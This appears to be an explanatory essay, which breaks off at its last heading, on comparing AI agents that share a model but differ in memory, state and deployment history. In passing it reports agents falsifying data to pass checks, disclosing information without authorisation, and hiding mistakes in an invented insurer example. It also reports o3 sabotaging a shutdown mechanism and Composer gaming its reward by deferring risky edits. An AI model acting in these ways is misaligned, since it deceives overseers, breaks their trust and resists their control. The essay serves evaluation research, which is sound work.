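# Comparing AI agents that share a model but not a history: persistent memory and learning during deployment

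## Why copies of one model are compared, and how memory weakens the comparison

A same-model comparison examines AI agents that run on one model but work in different teams or on different tasks, to learn whether the model or the setting explains their behavior. The answer matters most when something has gone wrong. Suppose several of a company's agents have been falsifying records. If the model is the cause, every other customer using it has the same problem, and the developer has to fix it. But if the agents are responding to what one department rewards, that department can change its rules within the week.

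A *model* is a trained network, identified by its weights, which are the numbers that training has adjusted. Copies with the same weights are the same model. An *instance* is one running copy, and two instances may share only their weights. An *agent* is a model doing a job, together with its instructions, tools, memory and current context. The *context* is the text the model can read when it acts, usually the instructions, the conversation so far and the output of the agent's tools. It lasts for one session, which is a single run of work. *Persistent memory* is stored text or records that outlast the session and that the agent reads in later ones.

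Vendors define these terms a little differently. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, which describes a service for running agents on Claude models, defines an agent as the model, the system prompt (its standing instructions), tools, connectors to outside software, and skills. A session is a running instance of that agent. Because the definition of an agent leaves out memory, two sessions that read entirely different memories can count as running the same agent. This is reasonable for organising software but unhelpful for comparing how agents behave.

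### The inference

Researchers might place several agents that run on the same model in teams with different incentives, then watch for a particular kind of misconduct, such as hiding mistakes.

If the agents hide mistakes at about the same rate everywhere, including in teams that gain nothing by it, then the incentives are a bad explanation, because they vary and the conduct does not. Suspicion falls on the model's *disposition*: what it tends to do because of its training, whichever team it works in. If the hiding turns up in one team only, the shared model cannot be the whole story, and suspicion falls on that team's incentives. (It can still be part of the story. A model might have a disposition to hide mistakes under time pressure and at no other time, in which case the team supplies the pressure and the model supplies the rest.)

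Differences of this kind can be very large. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) includes two scenarios in which an agent does nearly the same work: it analyses raw experimental data, checks whether the results pass statistical thresholds, and writes a report. In the first scenario the report is for a journal submission, and in the second it is for an application to renew a research grant. The same models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs in the first scenario, typically by manipulating the data until it passed, and in 4.5% of runs in the second. Because the models were the same in both, their weights alone cannot explain the gap. The researchers mention perceived risks, consequences, accountability and role expectations as possible influences, but two scenarios are too few to determine which of these explain it.

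*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately varied an agent's supervisor, peers and memory, running six models on 210 tasks under 16 arrangements of these conditions. An adverse supervisor pressed the agent to act before anyone had approved the step, and adverse peers presented shortcuts as normal practice. Agents disclosed information without authorisation in 16.5% of cases with no adverse condition, 60.1% with two and 50.3% with all three, so the effects of these conditions do not simply add up.

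The third condition in that design was the agent's own memory, which the researchers supplied ready-made. They treated it as a separate cause, alongside the boss and the colleagues. The inference from teams leaves memory out. It allows only two causes, the model and the team, so whatever one doesn't explain is attributed to the other.

### Interchangeable copies

Both readings assume that the agents are interchangeable. If they are, an agent moved from one team to another should behave like the agents already there, because its behavior depends only on the shared model and its present situation.

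For the usual kind of agent that is a fair assumption. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual design episodic, meaning that the agent takes a task, works on it, and resets, discarding whatever it picked up. The paper contrasts this with agents whose behaviour depends on state from earlier interactions, such as a coding assistant that retains a project's conventions for weeks, or a support agent that carries one case through many sessions. Such an agent need not run around the clock, but some state must persist. That state can be a permission, a login credential or an unfinished commitment, as well as a memory in the ordinary sense.

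Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, supply notation that makes the assumption easy to state. An agent's output y is a draw from the distribution

p(y | z, x)

where x is the input and z is the *agent state*: everything that fixes how the agent is likely to respond to a given input, which takes in the weights, instructions, memory, context and tools. It is a draw because models produce text by sampling, so the same z and the same x can yield different answers on different runs. Two agents are interchangeable when their z is equal. They will then have the same probabilities for every input, though not the same outputs every time.

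A comparison between teams is unconfounded only if z is equal across the teams. Any difference beyond chance must then be due to x.

We therefore have to decide whether a team's reward rule belongs to x or z. If the rule is in the agents' standing instructions, it is part of z, and two teams with different rules could never have equal states. It is tidier to supply the rule with each task, as part of x, so that z contains only what the agent carries over from before the task.

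Once agents learn, z changes after each exchange, depending on what the agent received, what it produced and what feedback came back. Agents in different teams meet different users, tasks and tool results. An agent's output also affects its next input, as when a curt reply draws an angry message or when the agent picks the next tool to run. Two agents that start out identical can therefore drift apart even within one team. These differences matter because stored experience affects conduct, as *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found in all eight models tested.

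### Four levels of learning

How much z can change depends on where the learning takes place. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to follow a system's behaviour over time instead of testing it once, and they distinguish a frozen system from three levels of learning.

In a *frozen* system, nothing carries over from one query to the next. A developer can get this behaviour by sending single, unconnected requests through the interface described in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. The interface is stateless, so by default the developer must supply everything the model reads with each request. If two departments send the same request to the same model with the same settings, z is equal by construction.

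Learning *within a context* leaves the weights fixed but lets information build up from turn to turn until the session ends. Ordinary chat products work this way. With the Messages API, the developer resends the whole conversation at each step and can write the earlier replies instead of using Claude's. An agent's history at this level is just text, so anyone can give the same history to two agents. A beta feature keeps the conversation on Anthropic's side, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request. The risk to a comparison is therefore small. It arises mainly when a tester gives a *probe*, a fixed test question or task in identical form, to one agent at the start of a session and to another after hours of work.

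The comparison between copies starts to weaken seriously when agents learn *through a store*. The agent writes to an external record and reads it in later sessions, while its weights stay fixed. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* documents a beta product of this type. A memory store is a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as a folder. The agent reads and edits it with its usual file tools, and a note in the system prompt gives its location. Each session otherwise begins with a fresh context, so experience carries over only through the store.

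Anthropic lists several common uses of memory stores, including giving each user, team or project its own store under a single shared agent configuration. An operator who does this for teams runs the same model, prompt and tools in every team, which on paper is an ideal same-model comparison, but each team's agent has a different memory. The operator does not necessarily choose what goes into those memories. One customer quoted in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* has document-checking agents that remember common issues between sessions, including some that its own staff had not thought of.

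Such memory is useful, but in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) worried that an agent that can store the right folder for a report can also store a technique for hiding its actions. At the time, he knew of no agent with the kind of self-directed long-term memory he had in mind, though he thought the components were ready.

Because the weights stay fixed at this level, removing the memory store should in principle return the agent to its original state. *Layered Mutability* (2026), a paper on self-modifying agents, relies on this in one experiment. Restoring an agent's original self-description and emptying its memory makes the input to the model byte-identical to that of an untouched control. The difference in behaviour between the two is then zero by construction if the provider's random seed is fixed, and close to zero otherwise.

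When a model learns *in the weights*, experience after release changes the trained network itself, so deleting text cannot reverse the change. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said in January 2026 that continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models, which developers train, freeze and test before deploying. It also notes that an operator can delete a harmful document from memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

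Composer, the coding model made by the code editor company Cursor, already comes close. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that turns users' reactions into a reward signal, adjusts the weights, runs a set of tests and deploys the result, as often as every five hours. Most other providers, according to Cursor, change the model only at a named release every few months. It is arguable whether Composer belongs in the fourth group, since Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out new versions that a provider releases. But its updates are frequent and come from live use, which is enough to upset a comparison.

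Training during deployment also complicates the comparison. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward rule did not penalise it for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues caught the change through monitoring and corrected the rule. If memory is kept in a separate store, there is an answer to whether such a habit is part of the model's disposition or a product of its history in deployment, but there may not be a sharp one when deployment is itself a form of training.

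Research is moving in the same direction. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) proposes an offline phase in which a model moves what it has learned in context into its long-term weights, then trains on examples it has generated. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that Google published a post on the method on 27 October 2026. The article treats the method as a design that might ship, not one that has shipped.

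Stores and weight updates can be separate for each user or team, or shared by all. If they are separate, agents come to differ from one another at the same moment. If they are shared, the agents stay alike at any moment but all change over time, so a company that tests one team on Monday and another on Thursday may be testing two different models under one name. Jackson and colleagues describe Composer's learning as shared, with versions for particular organisations still being explored.

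Shared learning can also make agents agree misleadingly. If every team's agents read and write one shared store, a bad lesson recorded by one agent is available to all the others, and the resulting misconduct may appear in every team. Anyone applying the inference would then mistake the misconduct for a disposition of the model.

### Twelve agents in two teams

In this invented example, an insurer runs twelve agents on one model, with the same weights throughout. Six work in a claims team that rewards closing cases fast, and six in an audit team that rewards finding errors. Each task comes with the reward rule the team will use to judge the work. Each agent has three months of its own memory in a separate store.

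The insurer then gives all twelve the same probes, with each team's usual reward rule attached. In every probe the agent has made a mistake and has to report on its work, and the testers count how often it hides the mistake. The claims agents hide it 30% of the time and the audit agents 10%.

There are four possible explanations for this, and any mixture of them could be true, although the inference above would lead us to blame most of it on the claims team's incentives.

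The most obvious thing for the teams to have in common is a *disposition*. But the audit team's 10% may not be the model's natural rate, because the audit rule and three months of auditing may both be holding it down. The 20-point difference between the teams may therefore not measure the effect of working on the claims team. The same model with no memory and no reward rule might hide its mistakes 5% of the time, or 25%.

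*Present incentives* means the task's current reward rule. Admitting a mistake keeps a case open, which counts against a claims agent but not an audit agent.

*History* means what the agents have kept from the three months. A claims agent may have noted in April that a case closed smoothly when the report left out an error, and have read that note at the start of every session since. Past incentives probably contributed, so the claims team still bears some responsibility. A new reward rule should change the conduct if present incentives are the cause, but if the cause is in the memories, the agents will go on hiding mistakes under the new rule. Some of the history may also have nothing to do with incentives, such as a strange run of cases or one bad-tempered supervisor.

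*Chance* can produce a difference because a model's outputs are randomly sampled. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), which covers agents that keep their stored identity while the underlying model is replaced, uses the term replication variance for the variation between independent runs of the same model in the same state. A difference counts as real only when it exceeds this variation. With ten probes per team, 30% against 10% would be three hidden mistakes against one, a gap that chance could produce. Chance also affects which agents are in the sample, and in a team of six, one unusual agent can shift the average. If five claims agents hide 20% of their mistakes and the sixth hides 80%, the team average is 30%.

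Leave chance aside for a moment and the gap between the teams can be split exactly. Write h(m, r) for the rate at which agents with memory m hide mistakes under reward rule r. Then

h(claims, claims) − h(audit, audit) = [h(claims, claims) − h(claims, audit)] + [h(claims, audit) − h(audit, audit)]

The left side is the observed gap of 20 points. In the first bracket, only the reward rule changes, so the difference measures the effect of present incentives on agents with claims memories. In the second, only the memory changes, so the difference measures the effect of history. Both brackets contain h(claims, audit), the rate for agents that have claims memories and work under the audit rule. If that rate is 10%, present incentives explain the whole gap; if it is 30%, history does; and if it is 20%, each explains half. The insurer has not measured this rate, because no claims agent has worked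 under the audit rule.

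## Deciding whether two agents count as the same agent

The insurer could estimate the missing rate from agents it has already tested, but only if they are similar enough to the untested ones. An obvious test is whether they are the same agent, but the several criteria for sameness give different answers once an agent has a history.

Suppose a claims agent started work on 1 April with an empty memory. On 1 July, three agents have some claim to be that agent:

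- The *fresh copy* started this morning. It has the April agent's weights and instructions, and its memory is empty.
- The *veteran* has worked since April and has kept three months of notes.
- The *updated copy* has the veteran's notes and instructions, but in June the provider retrained its weights on live use.

| Criterion | Fresh copy | Veteran | Updated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Yes | Yes | No |
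| Same weights and instructions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Continuous memory | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coherent beliefs and desires | If it shares the April agent's goals | If its goals have held steady | If its goals survived retraining |

### Weights and instructions

For questions about the developer, it makes sense to count two agents as the same if they have the same weights. The weights determine how an agent would respond to any history it might have, but not which history it has had.

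Two agents with the same weights can still be different agents, because each accumulates its own state as it works. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) treats this state as part of what separates an agent from a model. If having the same weights were enough, an insurer's claims agent and an unrelated homework tutor would count as one agent whenever they ran on the same model.

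If the criterion also includes instructions, those two count as different agents. Instructions can change an agent's behavior a great deal even when its weights stay the same. Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, studied a persistent agent called Ada, whose character comes from a document containing eleven values, sample replies and a description of its voice. In 200 answers to one question, the model with this document produced 55 different openings, judged by the first ten tokens (word fragments). Without the document, every answer opened the same way.

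But the first two rows of the table are identical, because nobody changed the instructions between April and July. Both criteria count the veteran, which is the difficult case, as the same agent. They also count the updated copy as a different agent, even if the retraining changed none of its answers. Applied strictly, the second criterion would count an agent as new after someone corrected a spelling mistake in its instructions.

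### Memory

In a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, John Locke made consciousness of past actions the test of being the same person. He imagined the soul of a prince entering the body of a cobbler, carrying the consciousness of the prince's past life. Locke thought anyone could see that this was the same person as the prince, and accountable only for the prince's actions. If we treat an agent's weights as its body, the updated copy is in the prince's position, because it has its old notes but a different network.

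Thomas Reid identified a problem with Locke's memory test in the eighteenth century. An old general remembers what he did as a young officer, and the young officer remembered being flogged at school, but the general has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. The same problem easily arises with agents that tidy their notes. An agent's July notes might cover June, and its June notes might have covered April, but the July notes might contain nothing about April. The usual solution is to accept an overlapping chain of memories as enough for identity.

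Stored memory also has an oddity that human memory lacks, which is that it is text. An agent that reads "closed the file in April" is in the same position whether it closed the file or some other agent did, and anyone can copy the folder. (Memory transplants exploit this to test how much of an agent's conduct travels with its memory.)

Copying raises a problem that Derek Parfit discussed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, surgeons transplant the two halves of a man's brain into two bodies, and each of the resulting people remembers his life. They are two people, so they cannot both be him, and neither has a better claim to be him than the other. The insurer could easily create the same problem by giving the veteran's folder to two new agents. Both would continue the April agent's memory, but they would handle different cases from then on.

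Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, not identity. Connection comes in degrees. This helps a tester, because the insurer can measure how much of an agent's conduct has carried over, while a yes or no about identity would be of little use to it.

### Goals

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, approach the problem through legal responsibility. In their opening scenario, set in 2030, a user lets Claude improve a slow home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself to help and brings in other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI comes to the user's door because something in the group used a defence contractor's network without permission. The Claudes might count as one agent, because they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory.

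Arbel and colleagues propose counting agents as coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. A bundle is any collection of AI processes that behaves as if it were rationally pursuing stable goals, whether or not anything in it is conscious. They trace the idea to Locke, though they put his view in modern terms, as one about causally unified mental states. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a similar approach to language models, in which we look for entities whose behaviour we can predict by attributing coherent and fairly simple beliefs and desires to them, without dividing the system too finely.

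They choose goals because a penalty deters only those who mind it. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

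We cannot tell from the weights alone which of these cases the seventeen copies resemble. Some evidence suggests that models differ in how they regard their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the machine held the only copy of them and that they would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. This is weak evidence, because telling models this also makes the shutdown sound more dramatic.

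They concede that bundles are hard to find in a swarm, that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, and that continuity of goals does not settle how much of an agent can be replaced before it becomes a different agent. To avoid having to count agents, they propose a legal entity, the "A-corp", that holds property and acts through a digital certificate. The AIs running it would have reason to share control only with AIs that share their goals, so stable units would form on their own.

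That might work for courts, but in a same-model comparison the goal criterion has a worse problem than vagueness, because applying it requires already knowing the result. Suppose the claims agents hide mistakes because they have come to value closed cases above accurate ones. By this criterion they are different agents from the audit agents, since their goals differ, but the insurer would need to run the comparison to find that out.

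### Scores for identity

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, try to replace the yes or no with measurements. They describe an agent by a list of attributes, such as its name, role and goals, and define its identity as those attributes that stay put:

I = { aᵢ : d(aᵢ at t, aᵢ at t′) ≤ ε for all times t and t′ in T }

Here d is a distance between two descriptions of an attribute, ε is the largest distance that still counts as no change, and T is the period under study. Whoever runs the test chooses all three, so an agent can count as the same over a week but not over a year. Perrier and Bennett also assume that closeness sorts an agent's states into non-overlapping classes, which isn't true in general. As in Reid's example of the general, an agent's state in April can be within ε of its state in May, and its state in May within ε of its state in June, while the April and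 June states are more than ε apart.

They then propose five scores, each from 0 to 1:

- *Identifiability*: start many instances from one prompt, ask each for its name and role, and take the share whose answers match a reference description.
- *Continuity*: the share of questions about earlier steps in a session that the agent answers correctly.
- *Consistency*: the share of pairs of answers to paraphrases of one question that agree with each other.
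- *Persistence*: how little the agent's account of itself and its goals changes from one session to the next.
- *Recovery*: after a misleading prompt has pushed the agent off course, the fraction of that distance that corrective prompts win back.

In a small demonstration with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, identifiability was 0 in all five experiments. Perrier and Bennett suggest relaxing the strict matching rule and do not conclude that the agent had no identity. Every score they tabulate is exactly 0 or 1, so the scores are a poor guide to differences of degree.

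The persistence score has a further problem. For sessions 1 to D, with Fₜ as the agent's self-description in session t, it is the average over successive sessions of

max(0, 1 − d(Fₜ, Fₜ₊₁) / (M + ε))

where M is the largest distance between any two of that agent's own descriptions, and ε is now just a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by M makes the score blind to the size of the change. An agent that drifts in a straight line over eleven sessions, in ten equal steps, scores about 0.9 even though it never turns back. One that alternates between two almost identical descriptions scores about 0. Nobody could use this number to decide whether a claims agent has changed more than an audit agent.

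More important for a comparison, the scores depend largely on what an agent can recall and how it describes itself. All twelve of the insurer's agents could give their names and roles perfectly and still hide mistakes at different rates. Perrier and Bennett found something similar when they tested an agent with and without retrieved memory. The agent scored perfectly on persistence in both conditions but made better plans without the memory. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) offers one reason why what an agent recalls doesn't always match how it acts. An agent may state its name, role, constraints and goals in separate turns without all of them ever being active together when it has to act.

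One way around this is to measure the pattern of an agent's responses instead of its self-description, as Tanner did with Ada. This measurement can also mislead. When the filler was one passage of bureaucratic text repeated over and over, Ada's responses appeared to contract as the context grew longer, which looked like a loss of character. Tanner found that the filler was the cause. With varied filler, there was no measurable change up to 150,000 tokens.

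Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that their framework covers single agents over fairly short periods. It compares an agent with its own past, but the insurer has to compare agents with one another after three months apart.

### A legal answer

Regulators face a practical version of this problem when they decide whether a product that has passed its checks needs checking again. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, for AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment. Under Recital 128, such a system counts as a new AI system, and needs a new assessment, when its intended purpose changes or when another change may affect its compliance. The Act's term for this is a *substantial modification*.

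As an exception, changes to the algorithm and performance of a system that keeps learning after sale are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. *Article 43*, in the Commission's text, also requires the provider to have put the planned changes in the technical documentation. So the veteran and the updated copy can both remain the same system in law, however much they have learned, if they learned as the provider planned, while the same amount of unplanned learning could make either of them a new system.

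*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), written for a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses borderline cases involving software that ranks job applicants. An employer may retrain the software on the past year's applications, which can change how well it performs for different demographic groups. Or the employer may change only the scoring weights and shortlist cut-off, using settings the vendor supplied, and alter the risks without changing the code or training data. Schnurr uses the original assessment as the reference point in each case, which gives providers a reason to consider carefully how broad to make it. General-purpose assistants usually have no such assessment to serve as a baseline.

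In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risks of surgery and a second to watch patients afterwards. The second system sets its alarm thresholds from the first one's estimates. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The second may now perform worse, though nobody has modified it, because its x has changed, in the notation used earlier, while its z has stayed the same.

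The Commission's draft guidelines of 2026 also bear on the seventeen copies. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal summary of the draft, agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose count together as one system for classification. The high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, so nobody has tested much of this in practice. Still, the legal approach judges sameness against a written baseline and for a stated purpose, which is worth keeping.

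### Exchangeability

A consistency test can manage with something weaker than identity. It needs the agents to be *exchangeable*, a notion that the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed. Two agents are exchangeable if swapping their labels would not change what the testers expect to observe, given what they have recorded about them. Write R for those records. For agents A and B, and any results a and b,

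P(A gives a, B gives b | R) = P(A gives b, B gives a | R)

Interchangeable agents, in the earlier sense of agents with equal z, are always exchangeable, but exchangeable agents can have different z. In the claims team described earlier, five agents hide 20% of their mistakes and the sixth hides 80%. If the testers have no idea which agent is the sixth, they expect 30% from each, and swapping two agents' names doesn't change their predictions. Once a tester finds a note in one agent's memory folder recommending that reports leave out errors, that agent is no longer exchangeable with the rest.

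Whether the insurer can treat its agents alike therefore depends on what it wants to know.

An evaluator who wants to learn about the developer's training can pool all twelve agents. They all run on the network that training produced, so if any of them hides a mistake, the training did not rule out such conduct. The analysis must still keep track of teams, because the testers expect a rate of 30% from a claims agent and 10% from an audit agent. Labels can be swapped within a team but not between teams, which statisticians call partial exchangeability. The pooled rate of 20% also depends on the equal mix of claims and audit agents. With nine claims agents and three audit agents behaving as before, the pooled rate for the same model would be 25%.

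If the insurer wants to know whether it can trust one particular worker, pooling misleads it. Suppose claims agent number four hides a mistake on its first probe, and the testers know that one of the six is an 80% agent but not which one. The chance that number four is that agent has risen from one in six to 44%. The chance that it hides its next mistake is then

0.44 × 80% + 0.56 × 20% ≈ 47%

The chance falls to about 27% for each of the other five agents, because the bad agent is now less likely to be among them. The team's average of 30% is wrong for all six, so a manager deciding whether to let agent four work on the files unsupervised needs that agent's own results.

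Answering the original question, whether the claims team's incentives explain the gap, requires the teams to be exchangeable. They are exchangeable if the testers would expect the same rates after swapping a claims agent and an audit agent while each desk kept its own reward rule. In that case, h(claims, audit) equals h(audit, audit) and history contributes nothing to the gap. The teams were exchangeable on 1 April because the twelve agents were identical copies. A company comparing human staff would have had to assign them to teams at random, because people differ before they start. Three months of separate memories have put the agents' exchangeability in doubt.

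A philosopher might object that the insurer asked whether its agents were the same and got an answer about what testers expect instead. Counting the agents also seems to raise the metaphysical question again. If seventeen spawned copies each hide a mistake, the evidence shows one agent's misconduct if the copies are a single agent, but looks like a widespread pattern if they are seventeen.

Measuring how strongly the copies' results are related does change the subject from how many agents there are, but testers don't need to settle that question. If seventeen copies carry out a single decision by their parent, they will all give the same result, and testing them all teaches about as much as testing one. If the copies decide separately, each result adds something. This is true whether the copies are called one agent or seventeen. The question of identity is harder to avoid for someone choosing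 which AI to penalise, or wondering whether deleting a memory folder ends anything that matters.

I think a more serious worry is that ignorance makes exchangeability cheap.

 

Testers who record nothing about their agents can treat them as interchangeable. Their average will still be a fair estimate for the group they sampled, but they can't use it to explain why the agents behave as they do. For that, they need to record anything that could plausibly change how they expect an agent to behave. So far the insurer has recorded which team each agent works in, but not what its memory contains.

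## Recording each agent's state, including changes to the weights

The insurer has to make those records before it runs any probes, because an agent that keeps memory may store a probe, and its earlier state can then be hard to recover. The inventory should cover all of z in enough detail for someone to rebuild the agent later.

| Item | Who can change it | How fast it changes | How to save it |
|---|---|---|---|
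| Model version | The provider, or whoever hosts the weights | Every few hours to every few months | Exact version name and date; a checksum if the weights are to hand |
| System instructions | The operator; the provider may add hidden text | Whenever someone edits them | Full text, with earlier versions |
| Self-description files | The operator, and the agent if it has write access | As often as every session | Full text, with earlier versions |
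| Memory store | The agent, and indirectly anyone it deals with | During any session | Dated copy of the whole store |
| Saved skills | The agent, the operator or an outside supplier | Whenever someone installs one or the agent writes one | Copy of the files, including their short descriptions |
| Current context | Everyone whose text reaches the agent | At every turn | Log of the exact text the model received |
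| Retrieval settings | The operator or the supplier of the memory software | At software updates | Search model and version, passage length, number of passages |
| Tools and permissions | The operator or the tool's owner | At any time | Definitions, versions and access rights, with a log of the tools' replies |
| Shared stores | Any agent or person with write access | Continually | Dated copy, with the author of each entry |

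A self-description file is a text about the agent's character, like the one that shapes Ada. A skill is a saved procedure the agent can reuse. Retrieval is the search that selects which stored passages are added to the context. A checksum is a short code computed from a file that almost certainly changes if even one character of the file does.

For Ding and colleagues, persistent state also includes lists of open tasks and the triggers that start an agent working without a request. Permissions matter too. If claims agents can close a case without approval and audit agents can't, the two groups will behave differently even if their notes are identical.

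The survey describes each item of state by six properties: what authorises it to influence an action, whom and what it applies to, whether anyone can revise it, where it came from, whether its effects can be undone, and whether it serves as evidence, a preference or something the agent will simply carry out. Knowing where an item came from is especially useful when comparing agents. A note that agent four wrote after a difficult case is part of that agent's history, but the same note is closer to an instruction if a manager pasted it into all six claims folders.

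### What reached the model

Even copies of all these files don't show what the model read. In *Memorix*, a paper on managing the files that coding agents depend on, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same written rules in eight ways. They ran nine tasks four times each, and each task depended on one rule. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads its rules from a file named CLAUDE.md. The researchers kept the model and the wording of the rules the same but renamed the file AGENTS.md, a name that other agents look for. Claude Code then went from following three of the rules in all four runs to following them in none.

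Memory search can also lead two agents with identical stores to read different parts of them. The best system that Zhang and colleagues examined delivered only 79% of the shared memory to every related task at the first attempt, and another delivered 58%. A saved skill may also go unread, because the agent usually sees only the skill's name and description until it decides to open the full text.

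The log should include the version number of any outside document an agent uses. On coding tasks that used the Torch library, agents passed 75.6% of the time with documentation for the right version, 71.1% with none and 37.8% with documentation for the wrong version. If the log recorded only a path to a folder called "docs", all the records would look the same. The safest record is the complete text sent to the model at each step, together with the tools' outputs.

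### The five layers

In *Layered Mutability*, Krti Tallam sorts an agent's changeable parts into five layers and scores each layer by how hard it is to govern.

| Layer | What it holds | How well people can observe it | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretraining | Broad knowledge and abilities | Only through behaviour | 0.07 |
| 2. Post-training alignment | Default conduct, refusals and norms | Only through behaviour | 0.08 |
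| 3. Self-narrative | Text about who the agent is | Well | 0.02 |
| 4. Memory | Stored experience, and the rules for what to store | Moderately | 0.61 |
| 5. Weight modification | Later weight changes that the agent's own activity feeds | Very poorly | 0.90 |

The score is

g = μ · c · (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

where μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects behaviour downstream, r is how easily someone can reverse a change and o is how easily someone can observe it. Self-narrative scores low despite changing most often, because anyone can read it and put it back.

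These numbers are illustrative, since Tallam chose the inputs by judgement and calls the result a conceptual instrument, not a calibrated one. Small adjustments to the inputs can change the order. Raising the observability of weight changes from 0.15 to 0.25, the figure Tallam gives pretraining, would lower their score from 0.90 to 0.60 and put memory first.

The layers are more useful for sorting the inventory by cause. Layers 1 and 2 are the developer's work and make up most of the disposition, as the term is used here. Layer 4 is history. Layer 5 is hard to classify because it is history stored in the same weights as the disposition, so a checksum can show that the weights have changed but not which kind of training changed them. The scheme has no layer for tools or the current context, so it can't replace the inventory.

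Tallam also recommends reviewing an agent at the pace of its deepest changing layer. The insurer's agents write notes daily, so a monthly copy of the system instructions would miss most of what happens. Restoring the instructions may also fail to restore the behaviour if the agent keeps its memory, as a small experiment in the same paper showed.

### Names and versions

If the insurer hosts its own copies of an open-weight model, it can compute a checksum for each team's weight files, and matching checksums show that the teams have the same weights. Most companies use a model through a provider's API and see only the model's name, so they can't make this comparison.

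A model name may refer to one dated version, or it may be an alias that the provider can point at a newer version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under an alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

A dated name is safer, but it may cover only what the provider counts as part of the version. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways a provider can cut costs without changing the model's name, including using a smaller model at busy times, storing weights at lower precision, shortening the context window and reducing the allowance for reasoning. A provider might also reuse its answer to a similar earlier request, which would make an agent given the same probe ten times look more consistent than it is. *Test Before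 You Deploy* (2026) adds that providers change safety policies without changing the address customers use.

In October 2025, researchers repeatedly gave the web version of xAI's Grok 4 a prompt about ethnonationalist pseudo-science, and it produced scores from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. Two weeks later, with no documented change of version, the scores ranged from 70 to 75, while the mean score through the API had stayed at 24.8. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) attributes the shift to an unannounced configuration change. This is a good inference because new weights would probably have changed the API's answers too. Elon Musk later reposted a message that cited people inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts, but xAI published no official account.

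An insurer that tracked only the model's name would have recorded no change. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that compliance documents are weakened in the same way, because the model they describe may not be the one customers now receive.

### Comparing output probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these numbers to look for changes to the model. They repeatedly send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Even if the model hasn't changed, the numbers differ slightly each time because they depend on the hardware and on the other requests the server is processing. Checking whether they are equal would therefore raise constant false alarms.

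Instead, they average each token's log probability over a set of replies, collect a second set later, and compute

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i in the two sets and n is the number of tokens. They then shuffle all the replies into two random groups many times. If the real S is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the two sets probably come from different distributions.

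In tests on altered copies of five small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is additional training of a finished model. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The researchers also followed 189 commercial endpoints (each a model served by one provider) for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They had no list of actual changes to check against, so they counted only very large jumps. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details and two did not reply.

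The 37 changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint would have roughly a one in five chance of changing during the insurer's three months. But the rate varied widely, from about two a year at one provider to none across OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

The method needs log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. It is also much worse at finding changes made through LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, or adapter. In one model, 256 steps of LoRA training moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. If a provider gave each customer or department its own adapter, anyone comparing agents that supposedly share a model would need to detect that change.

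### Comparing samples of text

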